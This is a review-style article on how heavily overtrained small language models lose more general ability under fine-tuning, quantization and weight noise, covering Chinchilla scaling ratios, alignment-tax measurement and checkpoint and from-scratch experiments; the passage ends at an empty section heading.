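# Overtraining, knowledge saturation and the fragility of small language models under post-training

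## What overtraining, saturation and the alignment tax mean

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text from the pieces before it. Small language models fit on a single graphics card, a laptop or sometimes a phone. Since about 2023, developers have trained many of them on far more text than the usual rule of thumb recommends, which researchers call overtraining. It improves a model without making it more expensive to run. But several research groups have since reported that the more text a small model is trained on, the more ability it can lose when developers later modify it, for example by training it to follow instructions. Researchers disagree on the cause, and their explanations depend on a few terms that need exact definitions.

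### From raw text to a finished model

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes two stages of development. In pretraining, developers train the model at massive scale on a simple task, usually predicting the next token. In post-training, they tune it to follow instructions, match human preferences and improve at particular skills such as coding. After pretraining alone, a model can continue a text fluently but does not reliably answer requests.

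Post-training normally begins with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example requests paired with good answers. Preference training comes next. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta used reinforcement learning from human feedback for its chat models. Human raters compared pairs of answers, and the developers trained a second model to predict those ratings, then adjusted the chat model so that its answers scored higher. For Llama 3, Meta chose direct preference optimization, which adjusts the model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate scoring model. The Llama 3 developers considered the more complex reinforcement learning algorithms less stable and harder to scale.

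Many developers then quantize the model, storing each weight in fewer bits. An 8-billion-parameter model fills about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Post-training quantization rounds the weights of a finished model without retraining it. People who want to reduce memory use usually try this first, according to *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024). Unlike fine-tuning, quantization adds no new skill, but both change the pretrained weights, and any such change can damage what those weights stored.

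### Loss, perplexity, learning rate and checkpoints

Loss is the error that training tries to reduce. For a language model, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next, averaged over a text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 2 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4, which is roughly like guessing among seven equally likely tokens. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) used perplexity on ordinary web text to check how much pretrained knowledge survives a modification, because for small models it is a smoother and less noisy measure than test accuracy.

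Training changes the weights in many small steps, and the learning rate sets the size of each step. In pretraining it usually rises briefly and then decays. Touvron and colleagues raised it over the first 2,000 steps and then lowered it along a cosine curve to 10% of its peak. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. A checkpoint from the middle of a run was trained on fewer tokens than the final one, and the learning rate was still higher when it was saved. Comparisons between checkpoints of a single run therefore mix these two differences.

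### Where the figure of 20 tokens per parameter comes from

Developers usually know in advance how much computing they can afford. They have to decide whether to spend it on a larger model or on more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. One of their three methods was to fit a formula to the final losses:

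L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of pretraining tokens, and the other five symbols are positive constants estimated from the data. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would incur, since text can't be predicted perfectly. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, which remains even if the model is trained perfectly. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite number of tokens.

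Pretraining takes about 6ND elementary arithmetic operations, so a fixed budget fixes the product of N and D. Doubling the model halves the text. The lowest loss lies where a 1% larger model and 1% more text would help equally, and in terms of the formula that happens when

α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β.

The ratio D/N at that point is the compute-optimal ratio. Its value depends entirely on the formula's constants, and those published by Hoffmann and colleagues imply about 70, not 20. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found the mismatch when they reconstructed the data from a plot. The fitting software had stopped too early, which a lead author on the original study confirmed. The refitted values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With N at 70 billion, the two sides of the condition balance at about 1.3 trillion tokens, or 18 per parameter.

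That agrees with the other two methods, which estimate the best allocation more directly from the training runs and put the optimum for a 1-billion-parameter model at 20.2 billion tokens. It also agrees with Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann and colleagues built as a test, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, against 60.0% for Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same amount of computing.

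Counting parameters differently hardly changes the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) tried three counts that differ by as much as 15.2% and got about 20 each time. Using different data may change the ratio more. On a separate collection of training runs, *Skaling* (2026) reports an optimal ratio that falls as the budget grows, while the Chinchilla formula predicts a nearly flat one. Extrapolated tenfold beyond the data, the *Skaling* approach gives 20 to 40 tokens per parameter and the Chinchilla formula gives about 380. Twenty is therefore a rule of thumb, and a model at 30 or 40 is not clearly past the optimum, though most of the models below are in the thousands of tokens per parameter.

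### Why developers go past it

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimising training loss at a fixed training budget. The rule leaves out the cost of running the model (inference), which grows with the number of parameters and continues for as long as people use it. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) describes inference as the dominant long-term expense of large models.

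*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) adds together the compute for training and for use, counting 6N operations for each training token and 2N for each token processed in use, where N is the number of parameters. Suppose a developer could train a 13-billion-parameter model and expects to run 2 trillion tokens through it. Running it takes 2 × 13 billion × 2 trillion, or 5.2 × 10^22 operations, while a 7-billion-parameter model would need only 2.8 × 10^22. Training the smaller model for long enough to reach the same loss uses up part of the difference, leaving a net saving of 1.7 × 10^22 operations, or 17% of the total. The exact percentage depends on the original Chinchilla constants, which overstate the value of extra training text, but the general conclusion that heavy use favours training a smaller model for longer does not.

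The formula also gives an estimate of the gain from longer pretraining. With the refitted constants, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens has a size penalty of 0.36 and a data penalty of 0.36. At 3 trillion tokens the data penalty falls to 0.06, while the size penalty stays the same. Each further token helps less. The gain is probably smaller in practice, because Sardana and colleagues found that formulas fitted on runs below about 100 tokens per parameter overestimate the benefit of more text at extreme ratios. Even so, across 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters, they never saw the loss stop falling, though they trained only the 150-million-parameter model as far as 10,000 tokens per parameter and the larger ones no further than 1,000.

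All of this uses pretraining loss to measure model quality. Sardana and colleagues found that pretraining loss closely tracks results on a broad set of tests, but they tested models that had not been post-trained. If post-training degrades a long-trained model more than a short-trained one, their calculation doesn't account for the difference.

### Tokens per parameter in real models

The published inputs to the ratio do not always agree. Springer and colleagues give 1.8 trillion tokens for Llama-2-7B, and Meta's Llama 3 paper gives the same figure for the Llama 2 family, but Meta's Llama 2 paper gives 2.0 trillion. Most authors describe OLMo-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, as having 1 billion parameters, but *Dolma* (2024), written by the model's developers, gives 1.2 billion.

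Some figures for newer models come from their developers, and others are secondhand. Bilibili's *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) covers Index-1.9B and attributes the recent progress of small models to better data and to training well beyond compute-optimal budgets. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) reports on a model trained on a single graphics card and takes the token count of SmolLM2-135M from that model's public card. Teke (2026), in *ufakzeka-1*, describes a Turkish model that cost about $286 in total. The figures for OLMo 2 1B, a Qwen3 model and Llama 3.2 1B come from *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025), which was not written by those models' developers.

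| Model | Parameters (N) | Pretraining tokens (D) | D/N | Source of the token count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70B | 1.4T | 1,400B ÷ 70B = 20 | Hoffmann and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B | 7B | 2.0T | 2,000B ÷ 7B ≈ 286 (257 at 1.8T) | Touvron and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B | 8B | 15T | 15,000B ÷ 8B = 1,875 | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| OLMo-1B | 1.2B | 3T | 3,000B ÷ 1.2B = 2,500 (3,000 at 1B) | Springer and colleagues |
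| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.23B | up to 9T | 9,000B ÷ 1.23B ≈ 7,300 | *Large language models and the entropy of English* |
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.135B | 2T | 2,000B ÷ 0.135B ≈ 14,800 | *L20-Edu-135M* |
| OLMo 2 1B | 1B | 4T | 4,000B ÷ 1B = 4,000 | *Large language models and the entropy of English* |
| Qwen3 (8.2B) | 8.2B | 36T | 36,000B ÷ 8.2B ≈ 4,400 | *Large language models and the entropy of English* |
| Index-1.9B | 1.9B | 2.8T | 2,800B ÷ 1.9B ≈ 1,470 | *Index SLM Technical Report* |
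| L20-Edu-135M | 0.1345B | 13B | 13B ÷ 0.1345B ≈ 97 | *L20-Edu-135M* |
| ufakzeka-1 | 0.151B | 13.5B | 13.5B ÷ 0.151B ≈ 89 | Teke |

Llama-3-8B was trained at about 94 times the compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, and SmolLM2-135M at about 740 times. The two cheapest models have the lowest ratios among the small ones because their makers could not pay for more training, but they are still at four or five times the compute-optimal ratio. L20-Edu-135M reaches 84.4% of SmolLM2-135M's average score on six tests with about 0.65% of its tokens. This gives a rough idea of the diminishing returns, although the two models also differ in data, architecture and hardware.

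### The alignment tax and how researchers measure it

The alignment tax is the loss of general ability that comes from training a model to follow instructions or human preferences. Researchers measure it by scoring a pretrained model on the same benchmarks (standard tests with known answers) before and after post-training and taking the difference. Forgetting is a broader term for any loss of a model's earlier abilities after it is modified, including by quantization.

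Springer and colleagues separately measured performance on the task that the fine-tuning targeted, such as following instructions, and on ten general benchmarks of reasoning, commonsense and factual knowledge that it did not target. The alignment tax is a drop in performance on those ten benchmarks. For each checkpoint, they picked the learning rate that gave the best result on the target task, so their figures show roughly how much general ability a developer would lose while trying to build a good assistant. A lower learning rate might have preserved more general ability but produced a worse assistant.

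A longer-pretrained model can have a larger alignment tax and still be better after post-training. Suppose a model scores 60 before post-training and 57 after, while a longer-pretrained version scores 63 before and 58 after. The tax grows from 3 points to 5, but the longer-pretrained version still ends 1 point higher. If it had ended at 56, the extra pretraining would have done net harm, which Springer and colleagues call catastrophic overtraining.

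These before-and-after comparisons are noisy for small models. Teke found that changing only the random seed of a training run shifted results as much as any change of recipe did, and concluded that comparisons from a single run are uninformative at that size. Without repeated runs, a two-point drop in a 150-million-parameter model may be only noise. The score before post-training can also mislead, because some developers mix instruction data into the pretraining text. To get a clean base model for comparison, Bilibili trained a second version of Index-1.9B on the same schedule with all such data filtered out.

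### Three candidate causes

The simplest explanation is that a small model has fewer parameters, so fine-tuning has less room to store new behaviour without disturbing old behaviour. If parameter count alone determines the tax, pretraining a model of the same size for longer should leave the tax unchanged.

The term overtraining suggests that the alignment tax depends on the number of training tokens per parameter. Kumar and colleagues' intuition for quantization is that a model compresses more information into its weights as training continues, so a disturbance of the same size does more damage. If the ratio determines the tax, the tax on a model of fixed size should keep rising throughout pretraining.

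A model is saturated when its parameters hold about as much information as they can, a limit that researchers estimate in bits per parameter. After that, new information has to overwrite old information. If saturation determines the alignment tax, the tax should stay low while the model has spare capacity, rise as the model fills, and level off once it is full.

Some authors instead use "saturation" to mean the point at which more text stops improving the loss. Sardana and colleagues looked for that point and did not find it, and Touvron and colleagues saw no sign of it in Llama 2 after 2 trillion tokens. Neither result shows that the weights had spare capacity, because a full model's loss could keep falling if training replaced less useful information with more useful information.

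Released models don't separate these explanations well, because developers tend to train every size in a family on the same text. Touvron and colleagues trained all four sizes of Llama 2 on 2.0 trillion tokens, or 286 tokens per parameter at 7 billion parameters, 154 at 13 billion, 59 at 34 billion and 29 at 70 billion. If the 7-billion model loses more in post-training than the 70-billion one, the cause could be its size, its ratio of tokens to parameters, or how saturated it is. L20-Edu-135M and SmolLM2-135M are a better comparison because they are almost the same size and their ratios differ about 150-fold, but they also differ in training data and design. To separate size from ratio, researchers would need to pretrain models of one size on the same data with different token budgets. Separating ratio from saturation would also require something like repeating text, which raises the token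 count but adds little new information.

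## Fine-tuning released models from different points in their pretraining

Some developers publish checkpoints from pretraining as well as the finished model. Researchers can fine-tune several of these checkpoints in the same way and see whether the ones with more pretraining make better assistants. This is relatively cheap because the developer has already paid for the pretraining, and it works on models large enough to be useful in practice. Springer and colleagues built their real-world evidence for catastrophic overtraining this way.

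### Three models and three kinds of fine-tuning

Springer and colleagues took six checkpoints from each of three open models. OLMo-1B and OLMo-2-7B come from the Allen Institute for AI, and Amber, a 7-billion-parameter model, comes from the LLM360 project.

| Model | Parameters | Pretraining tokens at the six checkpoints (trillions) | Tokens per parameter at the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
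| OLMo-1B | 1.2B | 0.04, 0.5, 1.5, 1.9, 2.4, 3.1 | 3,094B ÷ 1.2B ≈ 2,580 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 7B | 0.08, 0.5, 1.9, 2.5, 3.1, 3.9 | 3,896B ÷ 7B ≈ 557 |
| Amber | 7B | 0.12, 0.31, 0.75, 0.94, 1.1, 1.3 | 1,300B ÷ 7B ≈ 186 |

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned every checkpoint on three datasets. Anthropic-HH contains about 180,000 requests, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. Developers normally use it for preference training, but here the models were trained only to reproduce the preferred answers. TULU is a mixture of instruction datasets, from which they drew 200,000 random examples to save computing. LLaVA adapts a language model to accept images by first training a small adapter between it and a vision model, then fine-tuning the whole system to follow instructions about images. All three use supervised fine-tuning, so the experiments did not test how reinforcement learning would affect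 the same checkpoints.

They measured instruction following with AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares two answers to the same request and the score is the percentage of comparisons won. The usual opponent is GPT-4, but a 1-billion-parameter model beats GPT-4 so rarely that differences between checkpoints would hardly show. They therefore chose a weaker opponent with the same architecture as the model being tested, fine-tuned on the same dataset at a fixed learning rate, and used Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the judge. A score of 50% means that the model matches this opponent. Because the opponent changes with the model and the dataset, scores for OLMo-1B and OLMo-2-7B can't be compared, and only the trend across checkpoints of the same model is meaningful. For LLaVA, the target score was the average over five benchmarks of questions about images.

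Springer and colleagues name eight of their ten general benchmarks: ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge for reasoning, PIQA and Winogrande for common sense, HellaSwag for choosing the right ending to a passage, and BoolQ, COPA and SciQ. The models saw five solved examples before each question.

For instruction tuning, each checkpoint's learning rate was chosen from seven values between 0.000001 and 0.0002. The main results are averages over three fine-tuning runs.

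### The decline in OLMo-1B

Before fine-tuning, OLMo-1B improved on every benchmark with each increase in pretraining. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, however, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on ARC. PIQA and HellaSwag showed similar drops. Overall, the fine-tuned 3-trillion-token model performed about as well as the fine-tuned 1.5-trillion-token model.

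The alignment tax refers only to the drop in general benchmark scores, but the AlpacaEval score fell too. One possible reason is that answering requests well depends on general ability, so a model that forgets more also gives worse answers. Another is that longer pretraining makes it harder for a model to learn new skills. The AlpacaEval result alone is consistent with both explanations.

When models were fine-tuned on TULU, both kinds of score also declined with extended pretraining. Springer and colleagues place the inflection point, the budget beyond which more pretraining makes the modified model worse, at about 2.5 trillion tokens for both datasets. This estimate is rough because they tested no checkpoint between 2.35 and 3.09 trillion tokens. If the checkpoint at 2.35 trillion was the best, the peak could lie anywhere between its neighbours at 1.87 and 3.09 trillion (about 1,560 to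 2,580 tokens per parameter). The evidence for a decline after the peak also comes from only one checkpoint, the last.

### Where more pretraining did no net harm

Fine-tuning with LLaVA gave a more mixed result. The image score kept rising with more pretraining, so OLMo-1B had no difficulty learning the new task, but the later checkpoints forgot more. On ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande, the gap between the base model and the fine-tuned model (the alignment tax) widened. On PIQA, the losses outgrew the gains from pretraining, so the fine-tuned model got worse as pretraining went on. Springer and colleagues report catastrophic overtraining on only some of the benchmarks. A developer who cared mainly about images would still have chosen the last checkpoint.

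With the same fine-tuning and tests, they did not find catastrophic overtraining in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model at budgets of up to 3 trillion tokens. They also list a checkpoint at 3.9 trillion, but their stated conclusion covers only budgets up to 3 trillion. Their summary of where the effect occurs does not mention Amber, although their appendix repeats the experiments on it. They describe catastrophic overtraining as consistent across a range of models and tasks, but OLMo-1B is the only released model in which they describe a decline. The support for the broader claim comes from much smaller models that they pretrained themselves.

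The absence of the effect at 7 billion parameters does not show that size protects a model. At 3 trillion tokens, OLMo-2-7B has been trained on only about 430 tokens per parameter. OLMo-1B reached that ratio at about 0.5 trillion tokens, long before its decline. If the ratio determines when the decline begins, a 7-billion-parameter model would need about 14.6 trillion tokens to match OLMo-1B's ratio at 2.5 trillion. Amber's ratio is even lower, at 186 tokens per parameter.

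All three candidate explanations predict the 7-billion-parameter result, because OLMo-2-7B is larger, was trained on fewer tokens per parameter and is probably less saturated with knowledge. The two OLMo models also belong to different generations, so they differ in more than size and tokens per parameter. A better test would use a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters with far more pretraining. Llama-3-8B and the 8.2-billion-parameter Qwen3 model were both trained on enough tokens per parameter to be in or beyond the range where OLMo-1B declined. Studying checkpoints of either model would require its developers to release the intermediate weights.

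### Other studies that fine-tune checkpoints

Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, also fine-tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints on Anthropic-HH and the first version of TULU. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with two methods that mix in pretraining data, one throughout fine-tuning and the other phasing it out early. Both methods reduced the degradation, and on TULU the best score came from the final checkpoint. The decline in OLMo-1B therefore depends on the fine-tuning method as well as the length of pretraining, so the 2.5-trillion-token inflection point is not a fixed property of the weights.

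In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) also fine-tuned checkpoints on Anthropic-HH, but measured loss. On held-out examples from the same dataset, the loss kept falling as pretraining got longer, but on a related dataset it levelled off or rose slightly. When they compared the answers of the fine-tuned checkpoints, the later ones won close to half of their comparisons with the final one, so the last stretch of pretraining made little difference. This result is weaker than that of Springer and colleagues. It supports the claim that the benefits of more pretraining can stop carrying over to the fine-tuned model, but gives less support to the claim that more pretraining does substantial harm.

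The idea that long pretraining has drawbacks predates the term "catastrophic overtraining". In *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that a model draws on a steadily narrower range of its internal memory as pretraining advances. Models from later in pretraining were also worse at taking in new knowledge and at keeping what they had. Making the inactive parts of the memory more active improved both abilities, which suggests that the narrowing helps cause the decline.

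At much lower ratios, more pretraining helps. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) fine-tunes Pythia-1.4B, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters, from checkpoints taken after about 2.1, 21 and 210 billion tokens of pretraining. The training task gets harder in stages, each requiring the model to look one step further ahead. The latest checkpoint completed stage 24 with about one-ninth of the computing the earliest needed. It reached stage 57 within the computing budget, while both earlier checkpoints stopped at stage 27.

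These three checkpoints correspond to about 1.5, 15 and 150 tokens per parameter, so even the last is far below the range where OLMo-1B declined. The experiment also measured how quickly the model learned a new task, not how much it forgot. The two results are compatible if more pretraining first makes a model easier to fine-tune and only much later makes it more fragile. But the Pythia experiment cannot show when the change happens, or whether it happens for this kind of task.

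### Whether a small disturbance changes the outcome of fine-tuning

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, studied a different kind of sensitivity. They wanted to know whether a tiny change to a model's weights, made at the start of fine-tuning or partway through, leads to a substantially different model at the end. The procedure works as follows:

1. Start from a checkpoint and make two copies.
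2. Fine-tune both copies on the same examples in the same order, with every other source of randomness fixed.
3. At a chosen step, disturb the weights of one copy slightly. In most of the experiments the disturbance was equivalent to one extra training step on a random batch of examples, rescaled to a chosen size.
4. Finish fine-tuning both copies and compare them.

The main comparison uses the loss barrier. The researchers compute the loss at 11 evenly spaced points on a straight line between the two final sets of weights. The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on this line exceeds the loss expected from its two ends. For example, if both models have a loss of 0.1 and the model halfway between them has a loss of 0.5, the barrier is at least 0.4. A barrier near zero means that the two runs ended in the same low-loss region, so the disturbance made little difference, while a high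 barrier means that they reached different solutions.

For image models, longer pretraining made fine-tuning more stable. A 50-layer network fully pretrained on one image dataset and fine-tuned on another had barriers of almost zero, even after disturbances as large as 1% of the scale of its initial weights. Language models did not follow this pattern consistently. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned MultiBERT, a reproduction of the older BERT language model, from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 pretraining steps. They used five tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. The most heavily pretrained checkpoint had the highest barriers on two of the tasks, QNLI and RTE.

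They then repeated the experiment with OLMo-1B, using checkpoints at 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens and fine-tuning each on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Later checkpoints again had higher barriers. The first checkpoint had barely been trained, with only about 3 tokens per parameter, so the comparison between 1.5 and 3 trillion tokens is more relevant to overtraining.

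However, less stable fine-tuning did not mean worse results. For one of the MultiBERT models, Kwok and colleagues also report the accuracy on each task after fine-tuning:

| Task | 20,000 steps | 200,000 steps | 2,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 72% | 77% | 84% |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| QNLI (does the sentence answer the question?) | 84% | 89% | 91% |
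| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 64% | 64% | 66% |
| SST-2 (is the review positive?) | 88% | 91% | 92% |

The last checkpoint was the best on all five, including the two on which it was least stable. The study therefore does not replicate catastrophic overtraining, which requires the fine-tuned model to get worse with more pretraining. It shows that the same small disturbance can have a larger effect on a language model with more pretraining, which resembles progressive sensitivity. But a high barrier between two runs means only that they reached different solutions, and both may be good. In practice, barriers are mainly a problem for developers who want to average the weights of several fine-tuned models, which works badly when a barrier lies between them.

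Kwok and colleagues, citing Springer and colleagues, suggest that the last MultiBERT checkpoint may have become too closely fitted to its pretraining data. In support, they point out that before fine-tuning it was less accurate on QNLI and RTE than the earlier checkpoints. This evidence is thin because the scores are so close to guessing that the models had not learned the task. On QNLI, for example, which has two possible answers, accuracy was 44% for the last checkpoint and 54% for the first. The difference is therefore weak evidence of how closely the last checkpoint fits any data. MultiBERT's pretraining also went through the same text around 100 times, so it is closer to overfitting in the usual sense than OLMo-1B's.

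### What checkpoint studies cannot show

The biggest problem is that the learning rate was lower at OLMo-1B's 3.09-trillion-token checkpoint than at its 2.35-trillion-token one. If a low learning rate at the end of pretraining makes weights fragile, the later checkpoint would lose more in fine-tuning even if the number of tokens had no effect. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) examines this explanation. Springer and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They removed it in their small models by decaying the learning rate to zero in every run, but could not do this for OLMo-1B, whose checkpoints all come from one schedule.

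For the same reason, an intermediate checkpoint differs from the model a developer would have built with a smaller budget. *EvoLM* (2025) compares complete pretraining runs of 20 and 40 billion tokens with checkpoints saved at those two points in a run of 160 billion. The checkpoints consistently scored lower, both on general tests and on mathematics problems. A developer who had planned to train OLMo-1B on 2.35 trillion tokens would have let the learning rate decay fully by then. The resulting base model would probably have been better than the checkpoint that Springer and colleagues fine-tuned, but it might also have been more fragile. Their result therefore does not show that the Allen Institute for AI would have got a better assistant by planning a shorter run.

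The small size of the drops is another difficulty. A model that answers half of 1,000 test questions correctly has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, because its score depends partly on which questions were chosen. Two checkpoints tested on the same questions share much of this error, so the difference between them is more reliable than either score alone. Even so, a drop of 2 points on a single benchmark would be weak evidence. Drops on several benchmarks are stronger evidence, but they are not independent confirmations, since the same two checkpoints produced all the scores.

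The choice of fine-tuning learning rate can add to the noise. Springer and colleagues tried rates of 0.00001 and 0.00005 but nothing between them. If the best rate for instruction following is the lower one at one checkpoint and the higher one at the next, the second checkpoint gets much larger weight changes and may lose more general ability for that reason alone. Springer and colleagues' appendix helps readers check for this by also showing the results at each learning rate separately. Patil and colleagues addressed the issue by reporting results both for the learning rate that was best on the target task and for the one that was best on the general benchmarks.

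Repeating the fine-tuning three times shows how much the results vary between fine-tuning runs, but not how much they would vary if someone pretrained OLMo-1B again with a different random seed or order of text. The later OLMo-1B experiments by Patil and colleagues and by Kwok and colleagues do not show this either, because they start from checkpoints of the same pretraining run. Anything unusual that happened to the model between 2.35 and 3.09 trillion tokens would affect all three studies. Ruling this out would require pretraining several models of the same size, which is affordable only for models much smaller than OLMo-1B.

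## Small models pretrained from scratch to different token budgets

Researchers who want to vary the amount of text without also varying the final learning rate have to do the pretraining themselves. Springer and colleagues did this with models of 15, 30 and 90 million parameters, which are small enough to train many times. They pretrained each size in separate runs on 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 billion tokens of C4, a large collection of web text. In every run the learning rate rose during the first 10% of the steps and then fell to zero along a cosine curve, so each model comes from a complete run and is not a snapshot from a longer one.

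Every model in the sweep is past the compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter:

| Model | 4B tokens | 16B tokens | 64B tokens | 128B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15M | 267 | 1,067 | 4,267 | 8,533 |
| 30M | 133 | 533 | 2,133 | 4,267 |
| 90M | 44 | 178 | 711 | 1,422 |

OLMo-1B began to decline at about 2,100 tokens per parameter. The 15M and 30M models go well past that ratio, but the 90M model does not reach it.

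The ratios in the table are approximate. Springer and colleagues say that the three model sizes exclude the embeddings, which hold one vector for each of the 50,304 tokens in the vocabulary. But the layer dimensions they list give the 30M model at most about 14 million parameters without the embeddings and about 33 million with them. The same calculation gives the 15M model about 2 million and 11 million. The labels are therefore closer to total parameter counts, and the ratios would be much higher if they were based only on non-embedding parameters.

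### Adding random noise to the weights

A simple way to test fragility is to change the weights at random and see how much worse the model gets. Springer and colleagues did this as follows:

θ̃ = θ + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, γ²Σ)

Here θ is the pretrained weights, θ̃ the disturbed weights and ε the noise, which has a mean of zero. Σ describes how widely the weights varied at initialisation, and γ sets the size of the disturbance. Layers differ in the size of their weights, so the same noise everywhere would barely affect some layers and overwhelm others. Scaling the noise to the initial weights avoids this and gives models the same amount of noise however long they were pretrained.

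For a fixed γ, the noise damaged the 30M model more the longer it had been pretrained. Springer and colleagues call this progressive sensitivity. Random noise is unrelated to any task, so the growing damage can't come from a conflict between web text and a fine-tuning dataset.

More text makes the disturbed model worse only when the extra damage from the noise outweighs the gain from the text, and that gain shrinks as the token budget grows. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, going from 4 to 8 billion tokens lowers any model's loss by about 0.14, but going from 64 to 128 billion lowers it by only about 0.05. If the damage from the noise grows by more than 0.05 over that last doubling, the disturbed model ends up worse than it would have been with half the text. In the experiment, perplexity after the noise first fell and then rose as the token budget grew. The inflection point is the budget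 at which perplexity was lowest.

With larger γ, the damage was greater and grew faster with pretraining, so the inflection point came at a smaller budget. With small γ, it may not appear until the budget is very large. The inflection point therefore depends on the size of the later change as well as on the pretraining.

### Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate

Noise pushes the weights in random directions, while fine-tuning pushes them in directions that help with a task, so the two could do different amounts of harm. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ten datasets and give the main results for six of them:

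- GSM8K (school mathematics problems)
- Starcoder-Python (computer code)
- SIQA (questions about social situations)
- MR (whether a film review is positive)
- RTE (whether one text follows from another)
- TREC (what type of question is being asked)

They treated GSM8K as a sample of mathematical writing and measured how well the model predicted the text, not whether it solved the problems. For classification tasks, they computed perplexity over the possible labels.

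To compare models fairly, they needed fine-tuning to move the weights by about the same distance whatever the length of pretraining. Otherwise, a longer-trained model could have lost more simply because fine-tuning moved it further. They held the learning rate fixed and found that, in the 30M model, the distance between the weights before and after fine-tuning was roughly proportional to the learning rate and did not depend on the amount of pretraining.

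The results matched those of the noise experiment. At each learning rate, fine-tuning raised C4 perplexity more in models that had been pretrained longer. At high enough learning rates, C4 perplexity after fine-tuning fell and then rose as the pretraining budget grew, and the rise began at a smaller budget when the learning rate was higher. Perplexity on the fine-tuning task sometimes also followed this U shape.

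These results rule out parameter count as the only cause. The 30M models have the same parameter count, architecture and text source, and those with more pretraining lost more. The results also show that fragility can rise without any difference in the final learning rate, which was the main doubt about the OLMo-1B result.

Springer and colleagues' graphs for fixed learning rates almost certainly show loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, rather than perplexity itself. The graphs include only rates at which the reported C4 perplexity stayed below 6 at every budget, and a model this small can't reach a perplexity that low. The refitted formula predicts about 25 for a 30M model pretrained on 128 billion tokens, and about 6 for an ideal predictor. This doesn't affect the conclusions. A U-shaped curve stays U-shaped when converted from one measure to the other, and if the values really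 were perplexities, the increase in damage would be even larger when expressed as loss, because the perplexity of the undisturbed model falls as pretraining continues.

### Choosing the best learning rate for each model

Fixing the learning rate is artificial, because developers usually tune it. A longer-trained model might do well with a lower rate, which would change its weights less and so limit the damage. Springer and colleagues tested this by choosing the best of 27 learning rates for each model on validation data, then measuring the results on separate test data and averaging over three fine-tuning runs. Even so, extended pretraining eventually made the 30M models worse in several cases:

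| Dataset | Worse on web text (C4) after long pretraining | Worse on the task itself after long pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Yes | No |
| Starcoder-Python | Yes | No |
| SIQA | No | No |
| MR | Yes | No |
| RTE | Yes | Yes |
| TREC | No | Yes |

Springer and colleagues explain the differences between tasks by how the best learning rate changes as pretraining gets longer. They describe three scenarios:

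1. The best learning rate stays the same. The weight changes are as large as before but the model is more fragile, so it eventually gets worse on both web text and the task.
2. The best learning rate falls slowly. The model keeps improving on the task, but the smaller changes don't fully make up for the greater fragility, so it gets worse on web text.
3. The best learning rate falls quickly. The changes shrink fast enough to offset the fragility, and the model improves on both.

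The outcomes in the table match the scenario of a constant learning rate for RTE, a slowly falling one for GSM8K, Starcoder-Python and MR, and a quickly falling one for SIQA. TREC matches none of these scenarios, because the model got worse at the task but not on web text. This could have happened because the best learning rate fell so far that the small updates protected old knowledge but no longer taught the task well, or because the model lost some of its ability to learn.

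Fine-tuning with a lower-than-optimal learning rate can delay the inflection point, but it gives a model that is worse at the task.

Springer and colleagues go further and conjecture that progressive sensitivity would appear for any kind of modification. They support this with proofs for simplified linear networks, but their experiments cover only random noise and supervised fine-tuning. They left reinforcement learning and pruning (removing weights from a finished model) to future work. One likely exception is fine-tuning on data that closely resembles the pretraining data, since this is just more pretraining.

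### What still changes along with the token budget

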